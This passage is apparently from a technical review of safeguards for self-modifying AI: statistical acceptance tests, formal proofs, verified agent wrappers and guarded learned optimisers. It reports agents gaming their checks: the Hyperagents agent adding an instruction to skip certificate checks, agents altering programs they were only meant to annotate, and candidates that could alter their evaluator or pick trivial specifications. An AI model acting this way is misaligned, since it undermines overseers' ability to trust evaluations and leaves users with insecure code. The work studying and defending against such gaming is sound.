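The theorem depends on three conditions that the error budget can't enforce: the objective is fixed, the evidence is valid and fresh, and the candidate can't alter the evaluator. For the evidence to be valid and fresh, the system must freeze the candidate, the error limit and the sampling plan before it draws the test examples. Wu and colleagues say that dividing up an error budget cannot repair a badly chosen objective, contaminated test data or a changed evaluator. If the kind of task changes over time, the system needs a new argument that its test examples are still representative, and splitting the run into periods with a budget for each doesn't provide one.

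Even when all three conditions hold, the limit applies only to the stated objective. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment with Hyperagents, a system in which one agent edits both a second agent and its own procedure for making edits. Some of the benchmark tasks used websites whose security certificates nobody had independently verified. The editing agent then added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Such an instruction could raise the benchmark score on new tasks of the same kind, and then SGM would be right to certify it as an improvement in that score.

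The objective is also an average. A change can raise average performance and still make rare failures much worse.

### What a shrinking budget costs

As the permitted error gets smaller, each test needs more evidence. Suppose a candidate is two points more accurate than the incumbent and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting this. With Hoeffding's inequality, a gain of g requires about

n = 2 × [√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/0.2)]<sup>2</sup> / g<sup>2</sup>

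examples. At the first attempt α is 0.025, so n is 2 × (1.92 + 1.27)<sup>2</sup> / 0.02<sup>2</sup>, or about 51,000. The last column of the table gives rough figures for a test that counts only disagreements. It assumes that the candidate alone is right on 4% of examples and the incumbent alone on 2%.

| Attempt | Permitted error | Examples with Hoeffding's inequality | Examples when counting disagreements |
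|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 51,000 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 82,000 | 2,700 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 113,000 | 4,200 |

The choice of test matters far more here than the shrinking budget. Hoeffding's inequality is so demanding because it allows for the two models disagreeing on nearly every example, whereas they disagree on only 6%.

When the number of examples is capped, the system loses power instead. With a 5% error limit, SGM's betting test has a 29% chance of adopting a candidate that wins 55% of up to 512 comparisons. By the tenth attempt, that chance falls to 4.6%. Wu and colleagues calculate that no valid test using the same 512 comparisons could exceed 14.6% at that point. By the fortieth attempt, even the best possible test would detect the improvement only 4% of the time. This loss of power is alpha-death, and it sets in early if each comparison requires training two models.

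### The preprint and its revision

In their October 2025 preprint, Wu and colleagues wrote that no existing framework made such changes safe, and they presented SGM as the first statistical safety layer for them. Their main evidence came from CIFAR-100, where a change to two training settings in the sixth round reportedly raised accuracy from 56.05% to 61.56% over 30 random seeds. SGM accepted the change because the lower end of the plausible range for this 5.51-point gain was just above zero.

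The 2026 revision corrects this. Wu and colleagues found an average gain of 1.54 points when they matched the 30 pairs of runs properly. The larger figure had come from a different baseline. They no longer count this gain as certified, nor the gains on CIFAR-10 and LunarLander, a simulated control task. On CIFAR-10, 30 pairs of runs showed an average gain of 2.2 points, but one of the bounds they had plotted put the lower limit 66 points below zero. Thirty pairs are too few to certify a gain of that size with a formula that allows any single run to differ by up to 100 points.

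The revision also gives more credit to earlier work. Wu and colleagues cite Feng and colleagues on alpha-death and say that their own argument about its limits applies to repeated testing in general. In their experiments, SGM made the same decisions as a standard procedure for spending an error budget. This doesn't affect the theorem, which never depended on the experiments, but it means SGM is best seen as a known statistical method applied to self-changing systems, with much less experimental support than the preprint suggested.

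### When simpler tests do as well

The revision adds experiments in which the true effect of every change is known. In one, a program estimates the area under a curve by dividing the area into strips, and the system tries to find the best of seven strip counts. The program succeeds on a curve if its error is within a set tolerance. Wu and colleagues ran the search 2,000 times with each acceptance rule.

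| Tolerance | Acceptance rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final success rate | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 0.001 | Separate 5% test for each change | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | SGM | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| 0.0001 | Screening only | 0% | 61.0% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | Separate 5% test for each change | 0% | 61.0% | 859 |
| 0.0001 | SGM | 0% | 61.0% | 1,021 |

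A confirmation test was useful with the looser tolerance but unnecessary with the stricter one. Even with the looser tolerance, SGM's budget required more comparisons than an ordinary 5% test and brought no added benefit.

The other experiment simulated runs of 40 rounds with helpful, useless and harmful candidates. SGM made a false acceptance in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs, and separate 5% tests did so in 3.35% to 3.95%. However, SGM ended with lower performance and used more comparisons in all four settings. When even the best candidates helped only a little, it adopted 0.32 helpful changes per run, compared with 1.30 for separate tests, and finished with about a quarter of the total improvement. Almost all the false acceptances it avoided were of changes that had no effect, so avoiding them gained very little.

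Separate tests stayed below 5% over a whole run partly because the screening removed more than two thirds of the useless candidates before they reached a test. That result may not hold in other settings. With a longer run or a worse proposer, false acceptances would accumulate under separate tests but not under SGM. The case for a familywise budget is therefore strongest when the proposer is unreliable, the run is long and a bad change is hard to undo.

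The ImageNet-100 experiment tested SGM on a real learning system. SGM adopted one retrained image classifier and rejected the next, and the two tests used up two thirds of the lifetime budget. Separate 5% tests would have led to the same two decisions. On separate audit images, the rejected classifier was only 0.04 points more accurate than the one SGM kept. Wu and colleagues chose this design after an earlier one had produced no candidate worth testing. A single run with two attempts shows that the procedure works from start to finish, but it is too short to measure how often SGM makes mistakes over a long run.

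### Limiting the share of bad changes

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (November 2026), Gao, Qi and Cui dropped the familywise limit. Their method, TRUST, instead limits the "false evolution rate", which is the expected share of accepted changes that reduce performance by at least a set amount. This is a false discovery rate in which smaller losses don't count as errors.

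Like PACE, TRUST bets on the candidate one example at a time and accepts it once the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α. The difference lies in how it sets α. Take a run of 30 rounds with a total budget of 30%:

1. Each round gets an equal share of the budget, which is one percentage point.
2. A language model reads the proposed change and the history of the run, and may raise or lower the share. It does this before the validation starts.
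3. TRUST multiplies the share by one more than the number of changes accepted so far, up to a cap. With no acceptances, α is 1% and the wealth must reach 100. After four acceptances, α is 5% and a wealth of 20 is enough.
4. Whatever the result, TRUST deducts the round's share from the budget.

Each accepted change therefore makes later tests easier to pass, which counteracts alpha-death. The proof follows from the multiplication in the third step. Suppose TRUST has accepted R changes and then accepts a bad one. The run will end with at least R + 1 acceptances, so this mistake adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final share of bad changes. The probability of this mistake is at most α, so its expected contribution is at most α/(R + 1), which is the amount TRUST deducts in the fourth step. The deductions never total more than 30%. The proof doesn't depend on the language model's judgment, because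 poor advice can waste the budget but can't increase it.

Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with four other rules on two reading benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using two language models. A fixed proposer edited the agent's harness over 30 rounds, and each rule had 200 validation examples. SGM-H and SGM-B are versions of the 2025 SGM. SGM-H uses Hoeffding's inequality, and SGM-B uses a bound that accounts for how much the results vary. The table averages the results over the six combinations of benchmark and model, with five runs per combination.

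| Rule | Final gain, in points | Accepted changes that did not help | Helpful candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 50.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| SGM-H | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| SGM-B | 0 | None accepted | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14.3% |

TRUST had the highest average gain and beat PACE in all six combinations, though the greedy rule gained more than TRUST in two of them. The greedy rule accepted many more helpful changes than any other rule, but it also accepted harmful ones that undid part of the gain. On its worst benchmark, it fell an average of 8.5 points from an earlier peak, while TRUST's average fall never exceeded 0.3 points. Most of the improvement in reliability came from using a proper test at all, since PACE accepted even fewer useless changes than TRUST. TRUST's figure of 2.78% comes from only two of its 30 runs, so the difference between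 the two rules could easily be chance.

SGM-H accepted three changes across all its runs. Gao and colleagues see this as evidence that familywise control is too conservative, which is plausible, but Hoeffding's inequality accounts for much of the low count. With 200 examples and a permitted error of 2.5%, a candidate has to score more than 19 points above the incumbent to pass. At the tenth attempt under the revised budget, it would need 28 points. A familywise rule with a betting test would have been a fairer comparison.

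The guarantee behind TRUST is much looser than these results. With the settings used in the experiments, it ensures that on average no more than 30% of accepted changes lose ten points or more, but it doesn't cover smaller losses. Since TRUST compares each candidate with the latest incumbent, bio-creep could still occur through a series of nine-point losses without violating the guarantee. The experiments showed no sign of this, but the proof doesn't rule it out. A stricter tolerance would make the guarantee more meaningful, but tests on one benchmark suggest that TRUST would then accept fewer helpful changes.

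TRUST also reuses its 200 validation examples from round to round. Its proof therefore assumes that an unacceptable candidate still scores at least eight points below the incumbent, on average, on reused examples. Gao and colleagues offer no way to check this assumption from data, and memorised answers would violate it, as they would with PACE. The correction seems to matter. On one benchmark, 23% of accepted changes did not help with it switched off, compared with 10% at the usual setting and none at a stricter one.

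### When a change alters its own test conditions

All of these guarantees require that a change does not affect which tasks the system will face, but in practice it can. For example, an assistant that becomes better at tax questions may start to receive more of them. Sengupta designed SEA, the JPMorgan Chase system, with this problem in mind. SEA keeps the language model fixed and can change only its harness and a small component that chooses between written strategies. The programs that decide on changes run outside the agent and record every decision in a ledger, along with how much of the error budget it used.

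SEA's gate for harness edits uses SGM's budget and adds a penalty. It runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, calculates a lower limit for the gain, and subtracts the penalty, which accounts for how far the edit may shift the agent's future tasks. The penalty depends on a number that someone has to know or assume in advance. Sengupta doesn't prove that the combined method is safe, and says that when a theorem's conditions fail, its conclusion may still be true but is uncertified. In single runs on 52 programming tasks, SEA's other mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. Those runs did not include the gate, so they provide no evidence about it.

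### Protecting tasks that already work

Cai and colleagues turn their split between failed and previously successful tasks into an acceptance rule with two parts. The gain on failed tasks must reach a minimum, and the average change on previously successful tasks, up or down, must stay below a maximum δ. If the agent fails a share Z of its tasks, and the measurements are exact, the update is an overall improvement whenever

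gain from failed tasks > (1 − Z) × δ

If an assistant fails 20% of its tasks and δ is five points, the repairs have to add more than 0.8 × 5 = 4 points to its overall success rate, which means fixing more than a fifth of the failures. With real data, the rule also adds a margin for measurement error.

Over a series of updates, the error probabilities add up as they do in SGM, but so do the guaranteed gains. If the error probabilities total 5%, then with at least 95% probability the final agent is better than the first by at least the sum of the gains guaranteed at each step. SGM's theorem guarantees only that performance doesn't fall. However, the system must collect new reference data each time it adopts an update, because the new agent fails on different tasks.

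The rule also rejects every change once the assistant's failure rate is low enough. As the assistant improves, it has fewer failures left to repair, but the rule still requires enough repairs to make up for the full permitted change on successful tasks. With δ at five points, an assistant that fails fewer than about 4.8% of its tasks can't pass even if it fixes every failure and breaks nothing. If measurement error takes up another three points, that threshold rises to 7.6%.

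Cai and colleagues get past this ceiling with a second rule that uses the candidate's measured losses in place of the permitted maximum. A candidate that breaks almost nothing then needs only a small gain to be accepted, but small gains take more data to confirm. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of evaluations any reliable rule needs grows at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the distance to a perfect score. The number of samples their own method needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/u<sup>2</sup>, so halving the distance takes about four times as much data.

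They also tested how often candidates pass a rule of this kind. A language model wrote 288 changes to a harness for data-science programming problems, and only two passed validation on 48 tasks. When the researchers ran every candidate again on 56 other tasks, about 95 of the 288 appeared to meet the target. These estimates are rough, but a closer check confirmed that at least one rejected change improved results by 5.6 points or more on those tasks. In validation, its estimated gain on failed tasks had been 14.6 points, well above the required five, but the rule rejected it because the lower end of the range was 3.8. Few changes passed in this experiment because validation gave too little evidence to confirm the good ones.

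### When certified progress must end

Wu and colleagues prove that a system can certify only a finite number of changes, however good its proposals are, if the permitted errors of all its tests add up to a finite total, as in SGM, and there is a fixed limit on how strong the evidence from any one attempt can be.

If the allowed chance of a false acceptance shrinks with each attempt, a small test can become impossible to pass. Suppose each attempt uses eight comparisons that the candidate either wins or loses. A candidate that is no real improvement has a 1 in 256 chance, or 0.39%, of winning all eight. The allowed error is 0.42% on the third attempt, so a perfect result still passes. It falls to 0.25% on the fourth, and from then on even a candidate that wins every comparison is rejected.

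In general, suppose that no result is ever more than C times as likely with a good candidate as with a worthless one. If a worthless candidate passes a test with probability at most α<sub>k</sub>, a good one passes with probability at most C × α<sub>k</sub>. Adding these bounds over all attempts limits the expected number of acceptances to at most C × 0.05. With eight comparisons, C is at most 256 and the limit is 12.8. With 512 comparisons, the limit has 153 digits, so the theorem implies that certified progress must eventually end but gives no useful idea of when.

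A system can avoid the limit by using more examples in later attempts. If the gains stay the same size, the number of examples needed rises modestly, from 51,000 to 113,000 over 100 attempts. But gains can't stay the same size forever when the score has a maximum. An agent with 60% accuracy can improve by two points at most 20 times. Any longer series must include smaller gains, and under Hoeffding's inequality, detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many examples.

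The other option is to refill the budget. Feng and colleagues do this as old tests leave their window, and TRUST makes its tests easier after each acceptance, but neither method limits the chance of ever making a mistake. Starting a new 5% budget every year has the same drawback, because the total permitted risk would reach 50% after ten years.

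## Formal proofs about changed code and networks

A system that proves each change before adopting it doesn't need an error budget, because a correct proof doesn't depend on a random sample. The proof can still mislead if its assumptions are false or if it establishes something other than what people wanted.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, took this idea to its limit. His design may rewrite any part of its own program, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Its goal is a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect from now until its last time step, T:

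u(s, Env) = E<sub>μ</sub>[r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here s is the machine's state, which includes its program, Env is the state of its environment, and r is the reward at each step. The expected value is taken over μ, a probability distribution that describes how the environment reacts. The machine works as follows:

1. Its designer supplies axioms. They describe what each hardware instruction does and costs, the initial program, whatever is known about the environment, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and the utility function.
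2. While an ordinary program deals with the task, a proof searcher tries out many short proof-building programs. These can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording part of the machine's current state, so no invalid step can get in.
3. A proof-building program can also propose a rewrite.
4. The machine carries out the rewrite once a proof ends in the "target theorem":

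u(switch now) > u(keep running the current program)

The right-hand side includes everything the current program might do later, such as finding a better rewrite. Suppose a machine has 100 hours left and earns one point an hour. It finds a rewrite that doubles this rate but deletes the proof searcher, so switching would earn 200 points. If ten more hours of search are certain to produce a rewrite that triples the original rate, waiting would earn 10 + 90 × 3 = 280 points. The target theorem for the first rewrite is then false, and the machine keeps searching. A rewrite that doubled the rate and kept the searcher would earn 20 + 270 = 290 points, so it would be worth adopting at once.

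Greedy acceptance compares only current scores, while the Gödel machine's comparison also includes what it might find by waiting, which is why Schmidhuber calls its rewrites globally optimal. This optimality is relative to the machine's axioms and searcher, since a better program may exist that the searcher would never find.

The machine only has to prove which utility is higher, without calculating either one. Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to install. It may be easy to prove that this rewrite is worthwhile without knowing the exact gain.

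### Why it is impractical for learning systems

Randomness alone doesn't rule out such proofs, because the utility is an expected value. Schmidhuber allows for random environments and even unreliable hardware. If the axioms state that one lever pays out 60% of the time and another 50%, a short proof shows that the first is the better choice, although nobody can predict the next payout.

The first obstacle is modeling the environment. To prove that a new spam filter is better, a company would need axioms about the emails it will receive. If the axioms allow almost any kind of mail, hardly any rewrite of the filter is better in every permitted case. But axioms specific enough to allow a proof are probably false, and the machine could then use them to prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

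Even with a true model, the proof may be too hard to find. It would have to show how a network with millions of parameters behaves after thousands of training steps, and compare that with everything the current program might do instead. Schmidhuber's searcher is optimal only up to a constant factor, which depends on the initial probability it assigns to the right proof-building program. If that program has 20 instructions, each chosen from ten, its initial probability is 10<sup>−20</sup>. The searcher would then need around 10<sup>23</sup> steps in total to run the program for 1,000 steps, which would take three million years at a billion steps a second. A language model could guide the search far better, but it could not supply the missing facts about future mail.

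Even with unlimited computing power, the machine may have to pass over real improvements because some true statements cannot be proved. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, this holds for any consistent set of axioms that includes arithmetic.

A machine also can't justify installing a successor that uses the same logic on the grounds that whatever the successor proves will be true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove that everything it proves is true. In reply to a similar worry, Schmidhuber says that the target theorem already accounts for all later self-changes. That is correct, but it doesn't explain how the machine would prove the theorem for such a successor. Rewrites that simply do the same work faster depend much less on trust in a successor's proofs.

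### Edits that leave a network's output unchanged

Proving that two programs give the same output is often much easier than proving that one is better. Some architecture searches use this to enlarge a trained network without losing what it has learned. Net2Net, which Tianqi Chen, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens introduced in 2015, widens a layer by duplicating units.

Suppose a network's last hidden layer has two units, with outputs a and b, and the network returns

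y = 0.8a − 0.5b

Net2Net copies the first unit along with its incoming weights, and halves the outgoing weight:

y = 0.4a + 0.4a′ − 0.5b

The copy receives the same inputs through the same weights, so a′ equals a and the result is unchanged. If a is 3 and b is 2, both networks return 1.4. The argument holds for every input, including untested ones.

The proof of equality covers only the moment of the edit. If training continues, the two copies receive identical updates and the extra unit adds nothing. Net2Net therefore adds a little noise to separate them, which makes the equality approximate. Splitting the outgoing weight of 0.8 unequally, into 0.5 and 0.3, keeps the output exactly the same. The copies still become different under plain gradient descent, because the updates to each copy's incoming weights are proportional to its outgoing weight.

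Net2Net can also insert a layer that at first passes its input through unchanged. This works with ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, because applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. Network morphisms, a family of edits from 2016, extend the approach to other functions and to more complicated changes. The edit that Kuaishou's agent settled on, x(1 + tanh(Vx)), also preserves the network's output if V starts at exactly zero.

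These edits guarantee that the larger network starts out as good as the smaller one. It may still end up worse after further training, so the search has to test the result like any other candidate.

### Equivalence checking and rounding

Compilers and kernel optimisers also try to change how a program runs without changing what it computes. An equivalence checker can translate the old and new versions into logical formulas and use a solver to search for an input on which they differ. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the versions are equivalent for all inputs that the formulas cover.

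A compiler can speed up integer code by replacing division by two with a shift of the binary digits one place to the right. The two operations agree on every non-negative integer, but for −1, division in C gives 0, while the shift normally gives −1. A test suite containing only positive numbers would miss this difference, but a solver would find it. Loops are harder to verify because the solver can follow only a fixed number of passes unless it has a loop invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass.

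In an equivalence proof, the old program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a new one for each change. According to *lf-lean*, by the software verification company Theorem, people can similarly define one specification generator for a whole class of tasks, such as translating programs, so the human effort stays constant as the number of programs grows.

Numerical code complicates matters because computers round. With 32-bit floating-point numbers,

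(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

The 32-bit floating-point format cannot store −99,999,999 exactly, so it rounds the number to −100,000,000. Because of such rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result, and GPU kernels often reorder sums to divide the work among many processors. A proof that treats the values as real numbers would count the original and reordered versions as equal even when their outputs differ. Requiring the outputs to match bit for bit would avoid this mistake but would rule out many useful kernels.

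A compromise is to prove a limit on the difference. If a program adds n numbers one after another, in any order, the rounding error is at most about

(n − 1) × ε × (|x<sub>1</sub>| + … + |x<sub>n</sub>|)

where ε is the largest relative error in a single addition. For 1,001 numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, this is 0.006% of the sum of their absolute values. In a common 16-bit format it is 49%, which is useless as a guarantee, although actual errors are usually much smaller. Two orderings can differ by up to twice the limit. Even a tiny difference can change a decision when two classes have nearly equal scores, or lead two training runs to different final weights.

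### Agents with guaranteed outputs

An equivalence checker is little help with an agent whose language model may write something new each time. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, instead check what the model returns before the rest of the agent uses it. Their system writes an agent program and proves that it obeys a formal rule, whatever the models inside it produce:

1. The user states which inputs are valid and what must be true of the output.
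2. A language model, the planner, writes the agent in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It gives every call to a language model or neural network a contract, which is a condition that the returned value must meet.
3. The verifier checks that the whole agent obeys the user's rule as long as every contract holds. If the check fails, the planner tries again.
4. When the agent runs, a wrapper around each call requests up to five outputs and returns the first that meets the contract. After each rejection, it tells the model which conditions failed.
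5. If all five fail, the wrapper uses a simple fallback program that the verifier has already checked against the contract.

In one task, the agent adds annotations to a Dafny program so that the verifier can prove the program correct. Agents sometimes cheat by altering the program itself, so the contract requires a valid program that differs from the original only in its annotations. The fallback returns the original unchanged.

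Every returned value has either passed the check or come from the fallback, so the contract holds whatever the model's weights are. Banerjee and colleagues can therefore retrain the model without repeating the proof, which is an advantage over a statistical certificate for a system that keeps changing.

The planner can't weaken the user's rule by writing lax contracts, because the proof for the whole agent would then fail. After verification, SEVerA tunes the models where it can and keeps the agent with the best score on the training examples.

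| Task | Rule violations by the model alone | Success rate of the best earlier method | Success rate of SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny: annotating programs | 8.1% | 86.9% | 97.0% |
| DafnyBench: annotating programs | 10.3% | 81.6% | 89.1% |
| τ²-bench: retail customer service | 76.3% | 42.2% | 53.6% |
| τ²-bench: airline customer service | 68.4% | 39.4% | 52.6% |
| GSM-Symbolic: school maths | 10.6% | 44.7% | 66.0% |

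SEVerA had no violations on these tasks. It also searched for formulas that fit noisy data and stay within known bounds, and found a verified program for 33 of 35 problems. Two existing methods violated the bounds on 31% to 63% of the problems.

The absence of violations follows from the proof, but the success rates are measurements on fairly small test sets. The airline results correspond to 20 and 15 successes out of 38, a difference that could easily be chance. An agent that always used its fallback would also have no violations, but it would be useless for annotating programs. The proof assumes that the user's checking functions are correct and that translating the agent's Dafny code into the Python code that runs preserves its meaning.

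### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Proofs about existing software used to take far too much work to be practical for code that changes often. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude, in a collaboration with Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

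*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns fuzz tests into theorems. Fuzz tests are small programs that feed random data to a library to look for crashes, and many open-source projects already maintain them. The system compiles the library and its fuzz test into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor, with added checks that turn memory errors into crashes. Software then generates the statement that this program never crashes. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, a language for formal mathematics, and a separate proof checker verifies it. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the statement for the new version. The system penalises patches and logs them for audit, so that Claude can't succeed by just removing the code that might crash.

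Claude produced proofs for 239 fuzz tests. Each proof shows that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, with no memory errors or failed assertions. Some fuzz tests also check behaviour, such as whether data comes back intact after compression and decompression, and their proofs cover that too.

The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needs about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. People don't have to read the proofs because a program checks them, but they do have to trust the checker, the statement it checked, and the formal models of the processor and operating system. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and proved that the Linux kernel's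 zlib compression code conforms to the published standard.

The new method costs far less, but comparing it with seL4 makes it look better than it is. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel meets its specification, while most of the new proofs show only that one test program doesn't crash.

Lim and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small library that reads data from a stream. Its read function limits each request to the total length of the stream instead of the number of bytes left. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The library's fuzz test reads only once, so the proof that the test never crashes is correct even though the library still has the bug.

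One proposal is to replace fuzz tests with programs that can make any permitted sequence of calls to a library, so that a proof would cover every well-behaved user of the library. Such programs have been written for 29 libraries and published as challenges. Proofs about these programs are harder because the sequences can be arbitrarily long and earlier calls affect later ones.

The Anthropic and Theorem proofs apply to single-threaded RISC-V programs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports that the security firm Zellic has since published a proof for a complete Linux program on 64-bit x86, a much more widely used type of processor. Proving x86 code also removes the need to trust the compiler. Neither project covers the GPU code that performs most of the computation in training a neural network.

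### What a specification can express

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. They discuss an experiment in which Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe a software kit in formal languages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but it doesn't show that the rest of the code is correct. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technology but doesn't find the label "formally verified" reassuring, partly because people use it for very different claims.

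The spam-filter company might want to prove any of these claims about a change:

| Claim | Statement to prove | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The new email reader is memory-safe | No email under a set size causes an invalid memory access | The models of the processor and operating system are accurate |
| The faster kernel gives the same results | Outputs differ by at most a set amount for all permitted inputs | The model of rounding is accurate |
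| The support agent follows the refund policy | Every action passes the policy checker | The checker expresses the policy correctly |
| The new architecture catches more spam | Its expected accuracy on future mail is higher | The description of future mail is accurate |

The last claim can be written down formally, and it resembles the Gödel machine's target theorem. But proving it would require an accurate description of future mail, which nobody has. The company could prove that the new filter labels more of the 1,500 test emails correctly than the old one by running both filters, but that proof would only restate the test score. A computer can also check the mathematics behind a statistical certificate, but not its assumption about next month's spam, which depends on what spammers do.

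General theorems bound how well trained models perform on new data, but for large neural networks the bounds are usually too loose to distinguish between two similar architectures. Other proofs, such as convergence proofs for optimisers that fall back to a safe step, concern the training process and don't show that a model will do well on new data.

Easier proofs can still provide some safeguards. If an edit is meant only to save time, like AlphaEvolve's faster attention code, a proof that its output stays within a rounding limit could replace much of the testing for correctness. Proofs could also help protect the evaluator used to check other changes. SGM's error limit depends on the candidate being unable to alter the evaluator, and a proof about the sandbox could support that condition.

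A formal proof works as a safeguard only if the agent proposing a change can't also choose what to prove. An agent that writes its own specification could pick a statement that is true but trivial, much as an agent with access to its evaluator could make the test easier. For a change meant to make a model learn better, a proof can rule out crashes, memory errors and forbidden outputs, but evidence of improvement still has to come from data.

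## Optimisers that fall back to a proven step

SEVerA's guarantee does not require a proof about the language model inside an agent, because a wrapper checks each output and can return a verified fallback instead. Optimisation researchers apply the same method to training steps. A neural network that nobody fully understands can propose each step, as long as a simple program can reject it and take a step with a known guarantee instead.

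### Learned optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients, the slopes of the training loss, into changes to a model's parameters. People designed the usual optimisers by hand. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) measures the gradient on a small random batch of examples, multiplies it by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. AdamW also scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, and the newer Muon adjusts whole matrices of parameters together.

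A learned optimiser replaces the formula with a small neural network. In a design that Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, use as a baseline, the network reads each parameter's gradient and recent history and returns a direction d and a magnitude m. The program then subtracts

0.001 × d × e<sup>0.001m</sup>

from the parameter. Researchers train this network by having it train many small models and adjusting it so that their losses fall faster.

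Other researchers search for a new formula. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) describes the search over programs that produced Google's Lion. Lion's formula is short enough for people to read, and it doesn't change during training.

Every training example for a learned optimiser is itself a training run, so researchers mostly use small models and short runs. The optimiser then has to work on larger models and for far longer. Its errors accumulate, and each one can move the model further from the conditions the optimiser was trained on. In *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022) trained a learned optimiser on 100-step runs with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. On that task it beat SGD at first but began to diverge after about 1,000 steps, and on a different kind of network it diverged almost at once.

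More training doesn't necessarily solve this. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) report in *Celo2* that VeLO, an earlier learned optimiser, took about ten times as much computing to train as GPT-3, yet failed on models with more than 600 million parameters. Their own optimiser took 4.5 GPU hours to train and stayed stable on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. It rescales every proposed update to a standard size and lets the user set the learning rate. This limits how far one bad update can move the model, but the update can still be in the wrong direction.

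### Refusing a bad step

Suppose the learned optimiser is minimising f(x) = x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0. It starts from x = 1, where f is 0.5, and proposes moving to x = −3. That would raise f to 4.5, so the safeguard rejects the move and falls back to gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5. The slope at x = 1 is 1, so x moves to 0.5 and f falls to 0.125.

Now let the safeguard accept a learned step only if it brings f to at most 0.9 of its old value. The fallback always meets this condition, because halving x cuts f to a quarter. Each step therefore multiplies f by at most 0.9, and after T steps

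f(x<sub>T</sub>) ≤ 0.9<sup>T</sup> × f(x<sub>0</sub>)

After 22 steps, f is at most a tenth of its starting value. This bound holds wherever the proposals come from, even if they are random.

Accepting any decrease in f would not be enough, because a learned optimiser could move x from 1 to 0.75, then 0.625, then 0.5625, and so on. Every step lowers f, but x never gets below 0.5.

The 0.9 rule also relies on the lowest value of f being zero. If the function were x²/2 + 1, no step near the minimum could reduce it to 0.9 of its old value, so even the fallback step would fail the test. People rarely know the lowest possible loss in advance, so practical safeguards use a different test.

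### Two early safeguards

In *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020) measure how far the fallback would move the proposed point. This distance is zero only at a solution. In the example, the fallback halves x, so the distance is 0.5 at x = 1 and 1.5 at x = −3. Their method accepts a learned step if the distance is at most α times a reference value, where α is slightly below one (0.99 in their experiments).

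The reference is based on earlier accepted steps, for example the average of their distances or the largest distance among the last few. Good learned methods sometimes get worse for a few steps before reaching a better result, and a reference based on earlier steps allows for this.

The convergence argument has two cases. If the method accepts infinitely many learned steps, the reference shrinks to zero, and the distance shrinks with it. If it accepts only finitely many, it eventually takes only fallback steps, which converge by a classical theorem. Heaton and colleagues assume that the problem is convex (roughly, that the function has a single valley) and has a solution, and that the fallback belongs to a family of methods with proven convergence. They also assume that the distance grows without limit as points get farther from the solution.

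In one experiment, the learned steps diverged on data unlike the training data. With the safeguard they converged, and the method fell back to the proven step only at steps 2, 7 and 12. On data like the training data, most of the learned methods cut the computation by several orders of magnitude.

Vítků and colleagues instead take whichever of the two proposals has the lower loss at each step. A learned step is used only when it makes at least as much progress as gradient descent, so the hybrid keeps gradient descent's guaranteed rate of progress on suitable functions. Their theorem assumes a loss that is smooth and strongly convex (curving upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount). With SGD as the fallback, the learning rate must also shrink over time, and the gradients must be right on average with limited noise.

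Heaton's test needs an additional gradient at every proposed point, which the program can compute only after the learned step, whereas Vítků's guard can run both optimisers in parallel. In practice, each optimiser takes ten steps on the same ten batches, and the guard compares their average losses on ten other batches. If a gradient takes about as much computation as three loss evaluations, a step guarded this way takes roughly 2.7 times as much computation as an ordinary one, which is a lot for a large training run.

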